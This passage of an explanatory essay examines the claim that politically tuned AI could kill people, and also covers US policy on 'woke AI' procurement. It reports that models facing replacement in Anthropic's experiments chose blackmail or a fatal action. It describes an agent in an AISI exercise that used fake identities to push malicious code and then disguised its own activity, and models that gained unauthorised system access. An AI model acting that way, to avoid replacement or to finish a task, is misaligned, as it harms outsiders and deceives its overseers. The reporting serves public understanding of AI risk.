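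In a more extreme scenario, a fictional company executive's life depended on an emergency alert that the model could cancel. The model faced replacement, and its goal conflicted with the executive's plans. Most of the models were willing to take actions that led to the executive's death.

This is the closest experimental match to Musk's story, and it shows that a model can choose a fatal action even though its developers have trained it to refuse harmful requests. But the researchers "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and they called the fatal scenario "extremely contrived". In the worked example, this would be like deleting the plan of adding six people and watching whether the model did nothing or removed somebody. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the harm penalty in these models was sometimes too weak, but poor evidence about how often a model would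 have no harmless alternative. Nolan reports that the researchers expected this to be less common in real use.

The results also cut across the political divide that Musk draws. His own company's Grok blackmailed people at about the same rate as GPT-4.1.

### From pictures to actions

Gemini's image generator returned a picture and stopped, so it could not have killed anyone. But Musk was also worried about more powerful systems, and developers have since made some progress toward building them. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by using software on their own, can now affect people who aren't involved in the task.

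The best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks to find out what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

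Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 cases occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the worst of them, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, apparently as a roundabout way of solving the exercise. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

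Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or to succeed at all costs. AISI concluded that it misbehaved to complete its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution, much like the forced choices in Anthropic's experiment. But the faulty prompt does not fully explain the behavior, because the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly.

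In a follow-up investigation that October, AISI examined whether the model had thought the people were part of the simulation, which would be an obvious defence of its behaviour. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) treats the episode as a failure of alignment as well as of security. For the accompanying technical report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 frequently concluded that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

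This suggests that even a large harm penalty can fail. In the worked example, the penalty is 1 for each person harmed. If the AI persuades itself that the six people are not real, it counts no harm, and removal scores 0.99 again. The finding also makes a model's stated preferences look less reassuring, since a model that correctly says an attack would hurt people may attack them anyway.

Serious cases of such behaviour seem to be very rare and to cluster in exercises where someone has asked the model to break into something. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told (wrongly, because of a configuration error) that they had no internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly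 from its own testing and training, and found no other case as severe. It may have missed some, because the search did not include AISI's tests and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

None of these agents killed or physically injured anyone, and tricking a programmer is far less serious than executing people. But the incidents weaken the objection that an AI can only produce text and pictures. They also show that an agent without an overriding goal in Musk's sense can act against strangers when it persists at a difficult task and gives too little weight to other people's interests.

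Neither *Agentic Misalignment* nor the AISI incident involved a diversity goal. The agent that targeted a real programmer was looking for a piece of data in a made-up network, which is not a political goal. To show that diversity is an especially dangerous goal for an AI, researchers would need to give agents in the same situation different goals, such as a more diverse workforce, higher profit or less spam, and find that the diversity goal led to more harm.

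## How an argument about AI risk became a political argument

"AI safety" can mean stopping AI from killing people, which was Bostrom and Omohundro's concern, or stopping a product from giving offence. Much of what companies call safety work is aimed at preventing offence. Fortune (2023) links this work to embarrassments such as Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down after it began producing racist remarks, and gives the example of OpenAI blocking ChatGPT's answers to prompts about hateful, violent or adult material.

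The two overlap in practice, since companies use tuning for both, and a company that can't control what its chatbot draws may not be able to control what a more powerful system does. But a model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a polite chatbot might still help somebody plan a massacre.

In his March 2024 post, Musk reasoned that trying to avoid offence could make an AI dishonest, and that this dishonesty could lead it to kill people.

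### Whether political tuning teaches a model to lie

In December 2022 Musk equated training an AI to be woke with training it to lie, and in April 2024 he added the condition that the AI be powerful. His combined argument is that political tuning rewards a model for saying false things, that a model trained this way will deceive people about other matters, and that a powerful AI that deceives people could kill them.

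The idea that deception spreads doesn't depend on anyone's politics, and research has made it more plausible since Musk wrote. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes without telling the user. The resulting model also misbehaved on subjects other than programming, for instance by writing that AIs should enslave humans and by giving dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class on security, so the model had apparently learned something about secretly harming users rather than about bad code.

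That is still very different from adding ethnicities to pictures. To test Musk's version, researchers would have to train a model on politically convenient falsehoods and then check whether it deceives people in other contexts. The AISI incident shows why deception by a capable agent matters, but AISI did not trace Mythos 5's behaviour to political tuning.

The claim that diversity tuning is lying is much weaker. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false and makes to mislead. If a user asks for a picture of a doctor, the request doesn't refer to a particular doctor, so a picture of a Black woman misleads nobody. A picture of a medieval king of England as Black is false, but it looks like the result of a badly written instruction, not an attempt to fool anyone.

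Some of Gemini's behaviour came closer to lying. In *The Gemini Incident Continues*, Mowshowitz says Gemini refused to draw a white drill rapper, saying that the music has its roots in specific communities, but agreed to draw a female drill rapper with a gun. He called this lying to the user, because Gemini would have refused wherever the music came from. The stated reason was probably not the real one, but language models often explain their own behaviour wrongly without any intent to deceive.

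Google's hidden rewriting of prompts is a better example for Musk, because people designed it. But the complaint here is that Google hid the rewriting, and Google could have addressed that by showing users the rewritten prompt with the diversity terms still in it.

### Reactions to the claim

Direct replies to the March 2024 post seem to be rare. Most people with strong views on Gemini had already published them in February, and news reports on the post mostly just quoted it. In the wider dispute, commentators tended to address only one half of Musk's claim.

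The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the political argument, that the danger was censorship, without claiming that AI might kill people. In a June 2023 essay, he dismissed the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity as a category error and warned readers not to let "the thought police suppress A.I." By December 2024 he was calling AI a "censorship machine" and citing Gemini as proof. UnHerd (2024) quotes him as saying "it's 100% intentional. That's how you get black George Washington at Google." He may be right that Google intended to vary the people in its pictures, but it is hard to believe that it intended a Black George Washington.

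Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at *The New York Times*, saw that the episode becomes rather concerning if AI is about to get a lot more powerful, according to Mowshowitz's summary of his column. Mowshowitz agreed, and his own version of the argument is better than Musk's. He thought making a chatbot treat people even-handedly was easy compared with the problems that much more capable systems will pose, and "we are not passing the easiest of the tests we will face". His argument uses competence to connect the two meanings of safety, and it doesn't depend on diversity being a lie or on Google's politics being worse than anyone else's.

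Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that AI could kill everyone, wrote that he would rather call his field "AI notkilleveryoneism", since other people had co-opted "alignment" to mean "systems that scold users". People who associate "alignment" with being lectured by a chatbot have a reason to want less of it, and may then oppose work on keeping powerful systems under control.

Researchers who defended bias correction mostly argued that Google had done it badly. The Australian Academy of the Humanities recalls that critics accused DALL-E 2 of reproducing racial stereotypes as soon as OpenAI released it, so doing nothing had drawbacks too. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell proposed that a system should first work out what the user wants, then produce an accurate image for a historical scene or an invented one for an imaginary past. It would apply the developer's preferred mix only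 when the user hadn't specified anything. It would refuse only harmful requests, such as deepfakes, and asking for a person of a particular race would not count as harmful.

Mowshowitz found this "eminently reasonable" but said it was not remotely what Google had done. So one of Google's harshest critics and a defender of bias correction wanted more or less the same image generator. They disagreed about how much of the failure was due to incompetence, and Mowshowitz also thought people would struggle to agree on a default mix.

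In 2023, Perrigo objected that making a model less racist is largely separate work from making it more truthful. This is the most direct challenge to the "woke AI" framing. The two aims can conflict, as they did in Gemini's historical pictures, but that case doesn't show that they have to.

### Truth-seeking AI

Musk's proposed remedy is an AI trained above all to find and tell the truth. He explained the idea in an online discussion about xAI in July 2023, and the blogger Scott Alexander quotes his explanation at length in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk said that a "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking" AI would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He thought this was safer than programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use.

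He also worried about what researchers call the Waluigi effect, after a video-game character who is the opposite of the hero Luigi. The idea is that a model trained to be good must also learn what being bad would look like, and a small disturbance might flip it from good to bad.

Musk's phrase combines honesty, which limits what an AI asserts, with curiosity, which is a goal it pursues. An honest AI could truthfully tell people that it was about to kill them, and a curious one could lie to the subjects of its experiments. Musk's argument relies on curiosity to keep people alive.

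Alexander disagreed. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, he pointed out, and they usually harm the flies they study. A maximally curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might learn all it wanted to know about human happiness and move on, or decide that simulations of people took fewer resources to study than people. Alexander was applying the old argument about an overriding goal to curiosity, the goal Musk prefers.

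He also doubted that anyone could build such a system. Developers reward a model for behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. In one of his examples, an AI uncovers Mayan cities, sends probes to the moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity. But the goal it has learned is to be certain of the position of every atom in the solar system, and once it is powerful enough, the easiest way to achieve that is to empty the solar system.

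Alexander preferred an AI that follows orders, because its owner could order it to be curious and then order it to stop. If its owner made it maximally curious first, the owner could not undo that choice. His argument assumes that the person giving the orders is trustworthy, and Alexander acknowledged that Musk was trying to avoid making himself a dictator.

On the Waluigi effect, Alexander noted that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard against Nazism and that he had never seen it start praising Hitler. *Emergent Misalignment* weakens this reply a little by showing that a well-behaved model can become broadly malicious after training on bad examples. Musk, however, feared the effects of training on good examples.

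Alexander was more sympathetic to Musk's complaint than to his solution. He found it "creepy" to program one culture's morality into an AI, and thought it could block moral progress even if the values were good. Another critique, *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, points out that people mostly want the truth because it helps them get something else. An AI that valued truth for that reason would still need another goal, and its safety would depend on that goal.

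Musk does not seem to have answered these objections. His best reply would probably be that xAI trains Grok for many things besides curiosity, so Alexander was attacking a system that nobody is building. That may well be true, but the same reply would apply to Musk's picture of Gemini, and to make it Musk would have to give up the claim that curiosity alone would keep people safe.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

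In July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations on X. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares link this to an instruction for Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The instruction also required the claims to be well substantiated, but that condition evidently did not prevent the posts.

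xAI apologised on 12 July and gave a somewhat different explanation. The company blamed a software update, live for 16 hours, that had brought back old instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. According to xAI, the underlying language model was not at fault. But Musk himself, as Yudkowsky and Soares report, described fiddling with Grok's instructions without success and complained that the trouble lay deeper, in the model that the instructions were steering.

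Whichever explanation is right, the failure resembles Gemini's. Gemini depicted Black Nazis when Google tried to make its images more varied, and xAI's chatbot named itself after Hitler when the company tried to make it blunter. Neither company could predict how far its political instructions would push the system. The instructions leaned in opposite political directions, so it is hard to argue that progressive values are what make such instructions dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude more generally that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI.

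The episode shows that xAI had not achieved truth-seeking two years after Musk announced it as a safety plan, but it does not show that truth-seeking is a bad aim.

### Executive Order 14319

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post in February 2024 thought that Google had chosen the less risky mistake. He reasoned that complaints about a biased or dangerous chatbot could lead to regulation, while outrage over wokeness was "unlikely to cause any serious policymaker to want to regulate". On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*.

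Trump gives three examples in the order without naming any company. One AI model changed the race or sex of Vikings, popes and America's founders when asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. The third example is an answer that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. All three resemble complaints that users made about Gemini in February 2024, before Musk's post.

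The order's stated grounds are accuracy and neutrality. Trump writes that the model with the historical figures had been trained to put diversity requirements first "at the cost of accuracy", which is a much weaker claim than Musk's "at all costs" and much easier to defend. He also calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "an existential threat" to "reliable AI", though people who worry about AI usually reserve that phrase for human extinction. The order does not mention Musk or AI killing people, and there is no good evidence that Musk's post influenced it.

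The order tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". It doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public. The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from slanting its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the requirement to make such judgments visible by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) or similar documents. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor won't comply, the vendor pays to remove the system.

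The disclosure rule is a sensible answer to hidden prompt rewriting. But the order's definition of a language model covers systems that write text, so the order's first example, which is about pictures, is an odd fit.

The budget office's guidance arrived on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the office's director, Russell Vought (2025), told agencies to put the principles into new contracts, update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026 and amend existing contracts where practicable. He restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Vendors must at least supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and testing, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, such as results from tests using matching questions about opposing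 political positions. They should also apply the guidance to image generators where practicable. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) welcomed the aim but objected that vendors would be assessing their own systems and that most of the big AI companies already had contracts. Her main example was Grok. A coalition that included her organisation had told the budget office that Grok violated the order, citing its claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa and its use of Holocaust deniers' talking points. The government kept expanding its use of Grok, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people. Hickok is an advocate, but her complaint is a fair test of whether officials apply "neutrality" in both political directions, and by her account they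 had not.

By autumn 2026, the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, had dropped much of the order's language. K. Sophie Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency's new contract clause, which became mandatory on 19 October, mostly omits the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause does not seem to define, and can suspend a model at any time.

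Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected to earlier drafts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah", which became the title of Will's follow-up article (2026). She said the change reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was less relieved, because officials could still label content they disliked "ideological" and refuse to work with the company behind it.

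The Pentagon kept more of the original language. On 20 October it sent its purchasing officials templates for writing the principles into contracts and reminded them that compliance was mandatory (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The order therefore remains in force, but how strictly it binds a company depends on which part of the government is buying.

### "Woke" as a charge against Anthropic

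In February 2026 Musk turned the accusation from Google to Anthropic. He replied to the company's announcement of a $30 billion funding round by writing that its AI "hates Whites & Asians, especially Chinese, heterosexuals and men" and calling this "misanthropic and evil" (full post in Fox Business' *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'*, 2026). He gave no evidence in the post. Arctotherium's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 do put white people far below Black people, but they put South Asians at the top. By July Musk was writing that he had been "clearly wrong about Anthropic", as eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* (2026) reports. He was conceding that the company led the industry, not that its models were unbiased.

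David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" through the laws of Democratic states (quoted in 404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He called the company "radical left" and "woke" and said it was "putting American lives at risk" (Combs, 2026, *Pentagon declares Anthropic AI 'supply chain risk to national security'*).

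WYSU's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* (2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's wish to prohibit the military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The dispute did not concern diversity, but Trump called Anthropic woke after it tried to limit how the military could use AI to kill people. Musk's earlier warning was that a woke AI might itself kill people.

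Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, came closest to Musk's original claim. He said that Claude models "pollute" the military's supply chain because Anthropic's constitution, the document setting out the values the company trains into them, gives them a "different policy preference". The Decoder's *US military chief says Anthropic's AI models pollute the supply chain* quotes him as saying that soldiers could end up with "ineffective weapons, ineffective body armor, ineffective protection". Like Musk, he argued that the values a company builds into an AI could get people killed. But he was worried about an AI doing its job badly, not one pursuing a goal at all costs.

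Researchers could test this more modest mechanism. Zhou and Ackerman's writing experiment gives it limited support, since the models did worse work when the promised outcome was plainly harmful. A model might conceivably do worse work on a weapon too, but it is harder to see why it would on body armour.

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and the company sued. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September 2026 (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). As of 20 November, it was unclear whether the full court would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three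 major cases since 2018.
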